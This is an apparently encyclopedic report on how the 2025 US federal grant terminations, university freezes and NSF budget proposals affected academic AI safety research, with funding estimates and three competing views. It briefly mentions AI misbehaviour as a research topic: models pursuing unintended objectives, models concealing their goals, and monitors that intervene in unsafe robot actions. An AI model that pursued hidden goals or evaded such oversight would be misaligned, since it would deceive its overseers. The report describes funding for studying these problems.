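# The 2025 US federal science funding cuts and academic AI safety research

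## How US academic AI safety research was paid for before 2025

AI safety research aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. It includes work on alignment (making a system pursue the goals its designers intend), tests for dangerous capabilities, and ways for people to oversee systems that act on their own. AI companies and independent nonprofits do much of this work. University laboratories also do it, and they train many of the people the companies and nonprofits later hire.

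University science in the United States depends on grants, and the federal government is the largest funder. In 2025 it terminated many of those grants, froze money to several universities and proposed deep cuts to two agencies that matter for AI research: the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the national measurement and standards agency. How badly this could hurt AI safety research depends on how much of the field's money was federal before then. No direct count exists. Estimates range from under $10 million to more than $100 million a year, and they differ mostly because they cover very different kinds of research.

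### How a research group lives on grants

US universities normally pay professors for the teaching year. Professors raise the money for most other costs of a computer science laboratory: stipends and tuition for doctoral students, salaries for postdoctoral researchers (postdocs), travel, and computing. They usually raise it through competitive grants. *Spurring Science* (Schoeberl and Dohmen, 2023) defines a competitive grant as money for one research project, in contrast to a block grant, which funds broad, long-running work. NSF operates almost entirely through competitive grants. It has no in-house researchers building AI systems, according to NSF division director Michael Littman in GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*.

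A professor writes the grant proposal, but the university is the formal applicant. The eligibility rules in NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for AI safety proposals, follow this typical arrangement. NSF then pays the university, which hires the students and keeps the accounts. A project can therefore lose its funding because of a dispute between the government and the university, even if no federal official objects to the research.

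Part of each grant covers indirect costs, which are the university's shared expenses, such as buildings, libraries and administration. The university negotiates the rate for these costs with the government in advance. At a rate of 50% of direct costs, a grant with a total budget of $800,000 would provide about $533,000 for the project and $267,000 for the university. In practice the university's part is smaller, because the rate does not apply to some items, such as tuition and large equipment. A cap on the rate would create a shortfall in the university's general budget without reducing students' stipends.

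The government can withdraw research money in several ways, which affect a laboratory differently. A termination ends a grant permanently before its planned end date. If a doctoral student is in the second year of a three-year NSF grant when this happens, the professor has to find other funding for the third year or let the student go. A suspension also stops the spending, but the money may come back, so the professor has to cover a gap of unknown length. A university freeze withholds many or all of a university's federal grants, whatever their subject. This is harder to absorb because the other grants that might have supported the student have stopped too.

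A budget cut takes effect more slowly. NSF makes many of its awards as "standard grants", for which it commits the whole sum at the start. If Congress shrinks the agency's budget a year later, a student already funded by a standard grant may be unaffected. The cut instead affects the professor's next application and the students the laboratory would have admitted with that money. The president's budget request can propose a cut, but it has no direct effect on grants until Congress enacts an appropriation for the fiscal year (FY), which runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends.

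### Two meanings of "safety"

Federal agencies usually use the term "trustworthy AI", which in NIST's definition covers systems that are reliable, safe, secure, explainable, fair and protective of privacy. They rarely use "AI safety" in the narrow sense of preventing severe harm from advanced systems. Trustworthy AI includes helping a vision model read road signs in fog and removing racial bias from a tool that ranks résumés, though neither project has much to do with whether a highly capable system would deceive its operators. Trustworthy AI and AI safety in the narrow sense still overlap, since interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) serves both.

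NSF-funded safety researchers also have trouble defining "safety". The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, acknowledges that there is no single concise definition. Participants' examples ranged from keeping a drone from hitting the ceiling to avoiding catastrophic failures.

AI safety is a small research field even when defined broadly. For *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, trained a classifier to find papers on topics related to AI safety. It found about 45,000 published between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most. Research on AI safety in the narrow sense must be a smaller share, which ETO did not estimate.

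### What the federal government spent

The federal government spent about $3.1 billion on AI research and development in FY2023, according to NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research. Much of that went to defence and health agencies and to companies. Schoeberl and Dohmen counted 19,459 federal AI grants between January 2017 and May 2023. NSF awarded about 8,800 of them, or 45%, followed by the Navy with 2,300 and the National Institutes of Health with 2,000. NSF was therefore the obvious place for a university group to apply. It spent over $800 million on AI in FY2023, according to GovCIO Media, and funded about 500 new projects.

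NSF had published no breakdown of how much went to trustworthy AI, so the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science-policy nonprofit, estimated it in *Trust Issues*. FAS analysts searched the public award database of CISE, NSF's directorate for computer and information science and engineering, for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision". The search returned about 1,000 grants for each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022. The analysts drew 100 at random from each year, read the 500 titles and abstracts, and sorted the grants by hand into six categories by main purpose: robustness (which included safety), interpretability, fairness, privacy, improving AI's capabilities, and applying AI in other fields. They excluded grants that did not concern AI.

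By this method, about 10% to 15% of CISE's AI funding went to trustworthy AI in a typical year, with no upward or downward trend. Robustness received about 6%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. Privacy grew from under 1% in 2018 to 5% or 6% in 2022 (the study gives both figures). Including grants for which trustworthiness was only a secondary aim raises the trustworthy AI share to about 18%.

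The dollar value of those shares depends on the base used. FAS presented its figures alongside a total of nearly $800 million a year for all of NSF's AI research, but the analysts sampled only CISE, which spends part of that money. NSF's budget table lists $635.65 million for AI across the agency in FY2024, including $342.18 million (54%) in CISE. The table below applies the shares to both bases.

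| Category | Share of CISE's AI money, FY2018–2022 | If it held for about $800 million | If it held for CISE's $342 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI, main purpose | 10–15% | $80–120 million | $34–51 million |
| Trustworthy AI, at least a partial focus | 18% | $144 million | $62 million |
| Robustness, including safety | 6% | $48 million | $21 million |
| Interpretability | 2% | $16 million | $7 million |

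The right-hand column is safer to use because much of NSF's other AI money comes from directorates for engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences, where a grant is more likely to fund applying AI to some other problem than studying its trustworthiness. Even these lower figures are rough. Each year's sample had at most 100 AI grants, so a 2% share amounts to two average-sized grants, and a different sample could easily have doubled or halved it. FAS itself asked readers to treat the numbers cautiously because they depended so heavily on individual judgement.

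The sample also stops at FY2022, which ended two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it contains almost nothing from the years in which the safety of large language models became a major academic subject. The robustness category, the nearest thing to AI safety in the study, consists largely of work on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. The estimate is therefore of little use for judging how much funding went to AI safety in the narrow sense. A fair guess is that the robustness side of that funding was some fraction of $21 million to $48 million a year, but no one has published the fraction.

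FAS also found that NSF's dedicated programmes for trustworthy AI came to about $20 million a year, or 2.5% of the $800 million. Most of the money for the broad category must therefore have gone through ordinary programmes that carry no safety label. One example, recorded by AI Analytics, is *Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment*, a $599,969 award to Scott Niekum at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. It supports work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's preferences between its outputs. This is alignment research, but it is funded through a general programme called Robust Intelligence, so a search for federal safety money only under safety headings would miss it.

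### The one programme with safety in its name

NSF ran one programme specifically for AI safety, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), which offered $10 million in each of FY2023 and FY2024. Philanthropy paid for a quarter of the $20 million total. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the agency to pass on to researchers. The federal share was therefore about $15 million, or $7.5 million a year.

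NSF offered "foundation" awards of up to $800,000 over three years and "synergy" awards of up to $1.5 million over four. Synergy teams had to test their methods on a real system. Applicants had to state in plain English what safety meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and show how they would establish that it held. Littman told the GovCIO Media audience that the aim was to bring the safety culture that civil engineers learned from failed projects to software.

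The call was broad enough to include AI safety in the narrow sense. Its list of undesirable behaviours included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to a textbook description of misalignment, and it invited methods for inspecting the internal logic of trained models. It excluded projects that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate. It also excluded work on securing systems against adversaries, a large part of what FAS had counted as robustness, so SLES funding is not simply a subset of the FAS category.

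In the first round, NSF divided $10.9 million among 11 projects at 15 institutions, just under $1 million per project. Most of the projects concern robots, vehicles, power grids and other autonomous or physical systems. A Princeton team planned to build a supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes when it is about to do something unsafe. Researchers at the University of Virginia planned to stress-test the software of self-driving cars with rare but realistic situations. Two projects are closer to AI safety in the narrow sense. Harvard's is a theoretical study of the near- and long-term safety of generative AI, and a joint project of UCLA and the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign develops ways to check and enforce constraints on a generative model's output.

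The grant winners' backgrounds fit that pattern. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, most SLES investigators came from control theory, cyber-physical systems (computers that run machinery) or formal methods (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification). These established academic fields had their own idea of a safety guarantee and little connection to the alignment community that Open Philanthropy had been funding for years. The first round provided $10.9 million for AI safety if work on reliable robots counts, but perhaps $2 million if only the two generative-AI projects count, assuming their awards were of average size.

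The workshop participants also argued for public funding. They said that companies struggle to earn anything from safety and so give it a lower priority, and that academic researchers with government grants should take it up. FAS made a similar argument. It is persuasive for work that would help everyone and profit no one in particular, but many of those making it at the workshop received such grants. The ETO figures are also evidence against the strong version of the argument, since Google was among the three largest producers of safety papers in the world.

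A three- or four-year SLES grant from the 2023 round could run into 2026 or 2027, and one from the 2024 round could run a year longer. Most of this work would still have been under way when the terminations began.

### Philanthropy and other governments

Most funding for AI safety research has come from outside NSF, according to a tally of grants that one compiler put online in 2026. It lists 79 itemised grants from 2005 to mid-2026, worth about $764 million worldwide. Two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, provided $177 million and $144 million respectively. The British government provided about $233 million through its AI Security Institute and its Advanced Research and Invention Agency. NSF provided $20 million, which is less than 3% of the total and about a twelfth of Britain's amount.

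That comparison understates NSF's contribution. The $20 million covers only SLES, including the part that Open Philanthropy paid, and omits grants such as Niekum's. Several of the British sums are announced programme budgets, which may differ from what researchers have received. The tally also undercounts philanthropy, since Open Philanthropy's own annual totals add up to about $305 million, far more than its itemised grants. The compiler did not separate universities from companies and nonprofits, so the tally cannot show what share of an academic group's budget came from each source. It is still plausible that very little of the money that donors and governments explicitly labelled as AI safety came from NSF.

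The best-known academic AI safety centre also got most of its launch funding from philanthropy. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an academic AI safety group in the narrow sense, at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016 to work on making AI systems provably beneficial. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* records a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. It also lists funding Russell already had, which included about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and $280,000 from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The DARPA money was the only federal funding listed and made up less than 4% of the total.

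Russell had also applied to NSF for a grant of $7 million to $10 million over ten years, which would have changed that mix completely. Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the decision because such grants are very competitive and the answer was months away. The later grants on record also came from philanthropy. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*, Open Philanthropy added $200,000 for graduate students and postdocs in 2019. In 2021 it renewed its main grant with $11,955,246 over five years. CHAI's website names four sponsors, none of them a federal agency: Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the Leverhulme Trust and CITRIS, a University of California research institute.

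A centre's list of sponsors may not show all the funding that supports its work. Its professors can hold federal grants in their own names, as Russell did, and its students can bring federal fellowships with them. Philanthropic money can also bypass the university. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* describes a 2017 grant of $403,890 to an outside nonprofit, partly so that it could hire contractors and part-time staff to help CHAI.

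Donors also paid for computing at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,587,634 over three years for Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory to buy computing resources, considerably more than the maximum SLES award.

Groups built on federal money are found in the broad category. One is the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), which began in May 2023 with $20 million from NSF and NIST, as much as the whole SLES programme (TRAILS, 2025). It studies how to increase public trust in AI by involving people in its design, with an emphasis on human rights. A federal cut aimed at such work could badly damage the institute without affecting CHAI's main grants. However, two centres cannot represent the whole field, and no public dataset gives the funding mix of every academic AI safety group.

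In March and April 2025, the government froze or cancelled grants at Columbia, Harvard and other universities, and in April NSF began terminating individual awards. In May, the president's budget request proposed deep cuts to NSF and NIST, and the European Union launched Choose Europe for Science to attract researchers. In June, the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July, a Senate committee backed a much smaller cut to NSF, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. At the end of that month, federal agencies began suspending grants at UCLA.

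## Three views of what the cuts did

Many university scientists thought the cuts were seriously damaging American research as a whole, and that AI could not escape the damage. People familiar with AI safety's funding could answer that the field had little federal money to lose. The administration and its supporters said they were ending politicised projects and putting national priorities, including AI, first.

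Nearly all of this argument was about AI in general. Applying it to AI safety requires further argument, which its proponents mostly did not provide.

### Damage to the whole university

Kyunghyun Cho, a New York University computer scientist whose work helped lead to the transformer (the design behind ChatGPT), told Fortune that cuts aimed elsewhere would also affect AI (Goldman, *Trump's budget cuts threaten AI research, top scientists warn*, 2025). His main worry was a cap on indirect costs. An AI laboratory relies on the same buildings and support staff as the rest of the university, so a cap affects it whatever the president thinks of AI. Cho expected no exemption for AI. He did not think private money would avoid the problem either, because foundations and companies often pay indirect costs at the federal rate.

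He was also concerned about students and postdocs. Universities sometimes pay only 5% to 10% of a researcher's salary and leave grants to cover the rest, so smaller grants would push more new PhDs into industry. He also pointed out that universities do not have to do research and could fund themselves by teaching and charging tuition.

In *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America’s AI superiority*, University of Chicago professors Willett and Hoffmann (2025) supported their argument with historical examples, including AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold needed the Protein Data Bank, which decades of federally funded biology had filled. A cut to biology can therefore hold back AI even if the AI budget is not cut. In *Cut Research Funding, Weaken the Nation*, Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, credited NSF and DARPA with funding his early work.

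Gregory Allen, who directs the AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, focused more on people than on discoveries. In remarks that appear in AI News' *AI Research at Risk as Trump Administration Cuts NSF Funding*, he said that almost everyone with an advanced degree at an American AI company has taken part in NSF-funded research at some point. He called cutting those grants "robbing the future to pay the present". If he is right, much of the harm will take years to show, because students who do not start a doctorate in 2026 will not be available as researchers for safety teams to hire in 2031.

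Fear of losing a grant can do some of the damage even if the grant is never cut. Sudip Parikh, head of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, said in NPR's *Scientists reel as turmoil roils National Science Foundation* (2025) that even researchers who had kept their grants were afraid of losing them, and some had begun to discuss an exit plan. CSIS's *The NSF Is a Key National Security Pillar* warned that other countries were moving quickly to recruit them by offering stable funding.

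One part of the case applies directly to AI safety. FAS and the NSF workshop participants argue that public money has to pay for safety work that companies neglect. Independent researchers also need computing power, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) urged NSF to expand the National AI Research Resource pilot, which gives universities, small companies and independent researchers a fraction of the computing that the leading companies have. Margaret Martonosi, a former head of CISE, doubted that donors could step in, because philanthropy for science tends to go to a few universities. AI News quotes her saying that it does little for an aspiring AI expert "in an arbitrary part of our country".

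However, most of these examples concern making AI more capable. Willett and Hoffmann's list runs from ChatGPT to self-driving cars, and they were worried about losing ground to other countries. Someone whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI might not count slower progress on such things as damage. Allen's point about training is more relevant to safety research, since safety teams hire from the same pool, but it doesn't indicate how many safety researchers the country would lose.

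Cho, Willett and Hoffmann were also making forecasts. They spoke in February and March 2025, before NSF began terminating awards. The cap that Cho feared soon faced legal challenges. A judge temporarily blocked the National Institutes of Health's version in the 22 states that had sued. NSF announced its own 15% cap in May, and a federal court struck it down. By July NSF was again paying the rates it had negotiated with each university, but it was adding a clause to new awards that would apply the cap if the courts allowed it. Cho expected his own research to continue.

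### Little federal money to lose

The opposite view is that 2025 was a bad year for American science, but the cuts left AI safety research largely unaffected. NSF supplied less than 3% of the money in the tally of AI safety grants described earlier, and donors and the British government supplied most of the rest. AI companies pay for their own safety teams, so terminating university grants doesn't defund them. A doctoral student at CHAI whose stipend comes from Open Philanthropy would still receive it if Congress halved NSF's budget.

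Some people in the field had gone further and argued that it was better off without federal money. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a web forum where much early writing on AI alignment appeared, made this argument when NSF's safety programme was still a proposal. He thought NSF's involvement was "likely net-negative for the world" and gave a rough outline of why:

- The field already had so much money that NSF could not add much in proportion, and funding was growing faster than the number of people able to use it well.
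- He had talked to several people in AI alignment and related organisations who had taken government grants. He thought all of them regretted it, because the money had distorted their research.
- Funders like NSF had derailed other fields, nanotechnology among them, by changing what researchers had an incentive to work on.
- NSF's arrival would attract hostile people who would distract or disrupt the field.
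- Prestigious research on the dangers of human-level AI might encourage a race to build it. Habryka was least sure of this point, though he found it plausible that publishing *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on those dangers, had been bad for the world.

If Habryka was right, the end of a programme like SLES would be no great loss and might even help. But he named no grants or grant holders, and the people who confide in one well-connected critic are not a fair sample of NSF award holders. Open Philanthropy evidently reached a different view, since it helped pay for the programme. Habryka was also arguing about whether to start a programme. Stopping one halfway affects students who already depend on the money, whether or not the programme was a good idea.

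The funding record covers the field as a whole, so it shows little about how much a particular university group depends on NSF. Federal money might make up most of the budget for the control theorists in SLES or for a professor like Niekum.

Habryka's first point is also a reason to doubt the argument that AI safety had little to lose. If capable people are scarcer than money, the federal government's largest contribution may be the training Allen described, which a count of dollars leaves out. This seems to me the most serious gap in that argument.

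### From politicised projects to national priorities

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the administration's reasoning in a May 2025 speech, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the National Academy of Sciences* (Kratsios, 2025). He argued that more funding had not produced more discovery, citing biomedical budgets that had soared since the 1990s while new drug approvals stayed flat. He also said that industry now spends more than three times as much on research and development as the federal government, so agencies could concentrate public money on basic research and the national interest. He thought it far worse to spend more on the "wrong things" than to spend less on the right ones, and he said that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) initiatives degraded science. In *Trump Science Advisor Outlines Science Vision*, COSSA, an association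 of social scientists, took the remark about wrong things as a defence of the grant terminations, though Kratsios did not mention them in his prepared text.

NSF had already made this its policy. In its 18 April 2025 statement of priorities, the agency said that efforts to widen participation in science must be open to all Americans, and that research benefiting only groups defined by characteristics such as race or sex did not fit its priorities. It later said that the awards it was terminating included those on DEI, environmental justice and misinformation, and that researchers could not appeal. It named AI among the administration's priorities but promised to keep funding every field of science.

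Similarly, the May budget request would have cut NSF by more than half while keeping AI and quantum research "at current levels", as quoted by NPR.

The administration can make a better argument on AI safety specifically by citing later documents. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, which DARPA (2026) cites as a basis for its AI Forge programme. That September, the White House (2025) told agencies to emphasise better evaluation methods and the interpretability, controllability and steerability of AI systems in their FY2027 budgets. These topics are closer to AI safety in the narrow sense than much of what agencies had funded as trustworthy AI. Some outsiders who worry about AI risk were pleased, including Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), who called the plan's research programme "great to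 see".

Supporters in Congress and the press focused more on what the government had stopped funding. Senator Ted Cruz's Republican staff on the Senate Commerce Committee had reviewed 32,198 NSF awards and flagged 3,483 as politicised, including some on AI. In *27% of National Science Foundation Grants Went to DEI Projects, Study Finds*, the Daily Wire objected to an award of more than $1 million to a University of Pittsburgh researcher who had written that AI should not be neutral.

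*Gravy Train Ends* (Stepman, 2026), published in the Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, celebrated a fall in NSF funding for grants containing words such as "equity", "inclusion" or "underrepresented", from $3.4 billion in 2021 to $400 million in 2025. Stepman saw this as the end of a system that had paid people to attach fashionable words to useless work. The figures came from the Washington Free Beacon's *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001*, which also reported that the share of awards with such language fell from 34% in 2022 to 9% in 2025. The drop in share makes it hard to attribute the whole decline in funding to NSF making fewer grants.

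But counting words is a poor way to find politicised research. NSF had long encouraged applicants to explain how their work would bring more people into science, so a mathematician could use the word "underrepresented" in a proposal about topology. Astral Codex Ten's *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science* found that most of the grants on the Cruz list did not deserve the label, including a fellowship to study beetle horns. According to AI News, the senator's effort also flagged DeltaAI, a $29 million computing project at the University of Illinois that buys chips for AI researchers across the country. Word counts may also mislead about the fall in DEI language. Leif Rasmussen, who worked on the data, warned that applicants might be describing the same research in different words. Stepman conceded the point but doubted that it explained such a large drop.

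Stepman's article also does not show that the money went to AI. The budget request does not show this either. It kept AI funding level, which protects AI but moves no money to it, and Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) noted that level funding is a cut after inflation. "AI" is also a broad heading. An agency could drop every safety grant, spend the same sum on using AI to discover new materials, and truthfully report that its AI funding had not changed.

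The administration's more recent guidance makes that possibility hard to dismiss. *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), which sets the research priorities for FY2028, treats AI mainly as a tool for other sciences and drops the previous year's language about interpretability and controllability. It asks agencies to fund work that industry is unlikely to pursue, which could include safety research, but it does not mention safety research. In a longer report published the same day, Kratsios (2026), in *Science*, wanted to support individual scientists over "legacy institutions" and to fund a wider range of organisations. Money that moves to a national priority may therefore leave universities altogether.

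### Five disputed questions

These views differ on five factual questions. The people quoted above did not make forecasts about AI safety specifically, so the table shows what their arguments imply.

| Question | If the cuts did serious damage | If AI safety had little to lose | If money moved to national priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many AI safety projects lost money? | Many, including projects to which no official objected | Few, and most of them trustworthy AI in the broad sense | Few in the narrow sense, with losses concentrated in fairness and misinformation |
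| Did new grants keep coming? | They fell in AI as in other fields | They may have fallen, but most safety groups hardly noticed | AI grants held steady while other fields shrank |
| Do new federal programmes fund the same research? | No, or too little of it reaches universities | It matters little, and Habryka might prefer that they did not | Yes, through work on interpretability, control and robustness |
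| Did researchers leave for Europe? | Yes, especially those early in their careers | Few, because donors and companies still paid them in the US | Few, because AI remained a priority at home |
| Did donors make up the difference? | No, except at a few well-known universities | Yes, or there was little to make up | Partly, with private money sharing the cost of federal projects |

Cho and Habryka could both have been right about the part of the field each knew, if the cuts badly hurt university work on trustworthy AI but left CHAI and similar groups almost untouched.

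New grants are the best test of the administration's case, because the administration made a clear promise about AI and NSF publishes its awards. Lost projects are harder to count, because the total depends on whether to include all trustworthy AI research or only narrowly defined AI safety research.

AI researchers were moving between countries long before 2025, so a professor's move to Paris supports the scientists' warning only if the cuts contributed to it. A donor who doubles a grant to Berkeley does not replace the money that a laboratory elsewhere lost, even if the field's total funding stays the same.

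## How much AI safety work the grant terminations and university freezes hit

University researchers lost federal grants in two ways. From April 2025, NSF terminated grants because of their subject, mainly diversity and misinformation. Few of the AI projects known to have lost money this way were safety research, even broadly defined. The government also withheld money from whole universities over disputes unrelated to the research. These freezes affected much more computer science research and probably interrupted some AI safety work. Nobody has sorted the lost grants by whether they concerned AI safety, so there is no published count of the affected work.

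### How NSF chose which grants to end

NSF sent out its first large batch of termination notices on 18 April 2025, the day it published its new statement of priorities. The agency seems to have searched grants for particular words, although its *Updates on Priorities* (2025) told researchers there was no list of words to avoid. In June, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) wrote that NSF and two other agencies had admitted using keyword searches or titles to flag grants on blacklisted topics.

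Keyword searches would explain some odd choices. NSF ended a grant of almost $1 million to Portland State University for internships in the semiconductor industry. Andrea Goforth, one of the professors running it, told the American Institute of Physics that the reason was probably its name, "Diverse Internships in Semiconductor Careers". Eric Wustrow, an engineer at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant for studying internet censorship in countries such as China and Iran. In Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*, he wondered whether officials had just searched for certain words and ignored the context.

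NSF's specialists may have had little say in the terminations. Programme officers normally assess a grant before the agency ends it, and the researcher can appeal. But staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office then run by Elon Musk, had been at NSF since 14 April. Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* cites several people who said DOGE was the driving force behind the terminations. NSF declined to comment.

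Selecting grants by their vocabulary affects some kinds of AI research much more than others. A proposal on fairness in hiring software will mention discrimination throughout, while one on whether a model conceals its goals might use such words only in the paragraph about recruiting students. This method can also select grants by mistake, since "bias" is an ordinary technical term in machine learning.

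Thimons (2025), in *Tidy Tuesday*, counted 388 terminated NSF grants on 18 April and another 651 a week later. By 21 May, NSF's list had reached 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* (2025). The STEM education directorate accounted for 48% of those grants and 65% of the money, and the social sciences for another 18% of the grants. The rest of NSF, including CISE, lost fewer than 600 grants. The May total also includes cuts aimed at a specific university. AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) reported that nearly 200 of the grants belonged to Harvard, and NSF had ended those as part of the dispute with the university.

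The April terminations show more clearly which grants NSF chose because of their subject. Grant Witness' *NSF Summary*, whose totals match those two waves, lists 1,043 grants worth $616 million. CISE had awarded 85 of them (8%), worth $44.6 million (7% of the money). Many of the 85 may have had nothing to do with AI, since CISE also funds research on networks, algorithms and cybersecurity. Applying the share of CISE's AI money that normally goes to trustworthy AI would not give a useful estimate of how much AI safety work they included, because NSF did not choose them at random.

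### What the grant records miss

Most independent figures on the terminations come from Grant Witness, a project that Noam Ross, Scott Delaney and four colleagues run with volunteers. They collect reports from researchers who have lost grants and add details from NSF's award database and USAspending.gov. Since May 2025 they have also used NSF's official list of terminated grants, though they found more than 90 grants on it that had ended before NSF terminated them.

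NSF had not updated the official list since June 2025, according to *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026). Suspensions are even harder to find. They are not legally final actions, so public grant records omit them even when they have no end date. Grant Witness can record a suspension only if a researcher, a university or a journalist reveals it.

Funding can also stop without a termination letter. To find such cases among National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants, Grant Witness looks for active projects that have stopped receiving regular payments at universities with known freezes. This method cannot distinguish a government block from a university's own decision to pause spending, and Grant Witness does not apply it to NSF grants. If a computer science laboratory's NSF payments stopped without notice, the case would therefore be missing from the data unless someone reported it.

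The face value of a terminated grant can also overstate the money lost. NSF terminated an MIT grant on misinformation on 18 April 2025, about ten weeks before it was due to end. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the government had committed $881,188 to the project and had paid out $513,101. The termination therefore cut at most about $368,000, or 42% of the grant's face value.

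Across all fields, the loss measured this way is also much smaller than the $1.4 billion on NSF's list. Grant Witness' *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026) put the unspent money in grants that were still terminated at $693 million. By June the figure was $762 million. Scott (2026) explains in *NSF grant data update* that Grant Witness had begun to measure each grant's unspent balance as of the date of its first disruption, which raised the total, so the increase does not mean NSF had ended another $70 million of research.

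None of these records has a category for AI safety, but someone could create one using the award numbers and links to NSF's descriptions that Grant Witness publishes. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* used a small language model to sort more than 3,800 terminated or frozen grants into research areas based on their abstracts. Nobody has published a similar analysis for AI safety.

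### The AI projects known to have lost grants

The best-documented case is that of Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder. One of her three NSF grants funded research on AI literacy, including how to correct public misconceptions about AI. NSF ended it more than a year early without an official explanation. She told Miller and Zimmer, in *National Science Foundation terminates hundreds of active research awards*, that she had thought the grant was "totally safe", and she guessed that the word "misinformation" in its abstract was to blame. Her project was not AI safety research in either the narrow or the broad sense, because even the broad sense covers only research on the properties of AI systems.

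The Indianapolis Business Journal also mentioned researchers who were trying to help people detect deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI). This work is harder to classify, but it belongs in neither category because it does not make a model itself more trustworthy or less dangerous. Some would still call it safety work because it protects people against a misuse of AI.

Another computer scientist lost a grant to study how AI could reduce bias in medical information. The project treated AI as a remedy for bias rather than studying bias in medical AI. It has some connection with fairness, so it could count as trustworthy AI in the broad sense, but it is not AI safety in the narrow sense.

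The clearest loss in the broad category was a Department of Defense grant for fairness research. UCLA's *2025 Federal Administration Transition* reports that the department's cuts in spring 2025 included a $9 million university grant for developing equitable AI and machine-learning models. The grant was nearly as large as NSF's whole first round of SLES awards.

Nextgov/FCW obtained a spreadsheet of about 430 terminated grants, which also included work on "artificial intelligence advancement" and on protecting cyber-physical systems. Many SLES investigators specialize in cyber-physical systems, so the grants for protecting them are the most likely of the April terminations to resemble SLES research. But the article names no projects, and protecting a power grid from hackers may not involve AI.

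These cases fit the prediction that grants terminated for their subject would mostly be about fairness and misinformation, but the sample is small. Reporters looked for projects that readers would find surprising or sympathetic, and they did not cover most of the 85 CISE grants.

### Universities cut off regardless of subject

Columbia was one of the first universities whose funding the government cut. In March 2025, the government cancelled about $400 million in grants and contracts, citing the university's handling of antisemitism. In July, Columbia agreed to pay just over $220 million, and the government agreed to restore most of the grants. These figures are for the whole university, so they do not show what happened to its AI researchers.

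A settlement may also fail to restore grants that NSF terminated because of their subject. Northwestern University reached a deal that restored its frozen federal money, but The Daily Northwestern (2025) reported in December that NSF's terminations there were still in effect.

Harvard lost far more. By 5 June 2025, the government had cut over $2.2 billion in multiyear funding across nearly 1,000 grants and contracts, according to Harvard Magazine's *What Research Is at Risk in Harvard’s Federal Funding Cuts?* (2025). NSF terminated about 75% of its grants to the university. One terminated grant, worth $566,128, funded AI methods to search for new drugs, which is an application of AI and not safety research.

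Harvard sued over the terminations. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled them illegal and permanently barred the agencies from similar action against the university, as Scientific American's *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* recounts. In the meantime, Harvard had set aside an extra $250 million for research to cover part of the gap. Its Faculty of Arts and Sciences used its share to pay 80% of operating expenses on terminated grants held by tenure-track professors, and also covered tuition and stipends for its graduate students whose grants had ended. A doctoral student there might therefore have kept a stipend throughout, which a student at a poorer university could not have expected.

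Some AI safety researchers at Harvard also had private funding, which a federal freeze could not stop. Open Philanthropy had recommended $1 million over two years for Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas to study interpretability, controllability and safety, including whether language models form internal models of their users.

NSF suspended grants to UCLA on 30 July 2025, the day after the Justice Department announced that the university had violated civil rights law. In its letter, NSF accused UCLA of racial discrimination in admissions and of failing to prevent antisemitism, but gave no reason specific to any research project. In an email reported by the Daily Bruin (2025), a vice chancellor told researchers that about 800 grants were suspended, including 500 from NIH and 300 from NSF, and that the holders must stop spending at once. UCLA could not receive new awards, and according to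 the Daily Bruin (2025), the government told it to withdraw a proposal it had already submitted. The frozen money came to $584 million across all agencies, and the administration was demanding $1 billion to settle the antisemitism allegations.

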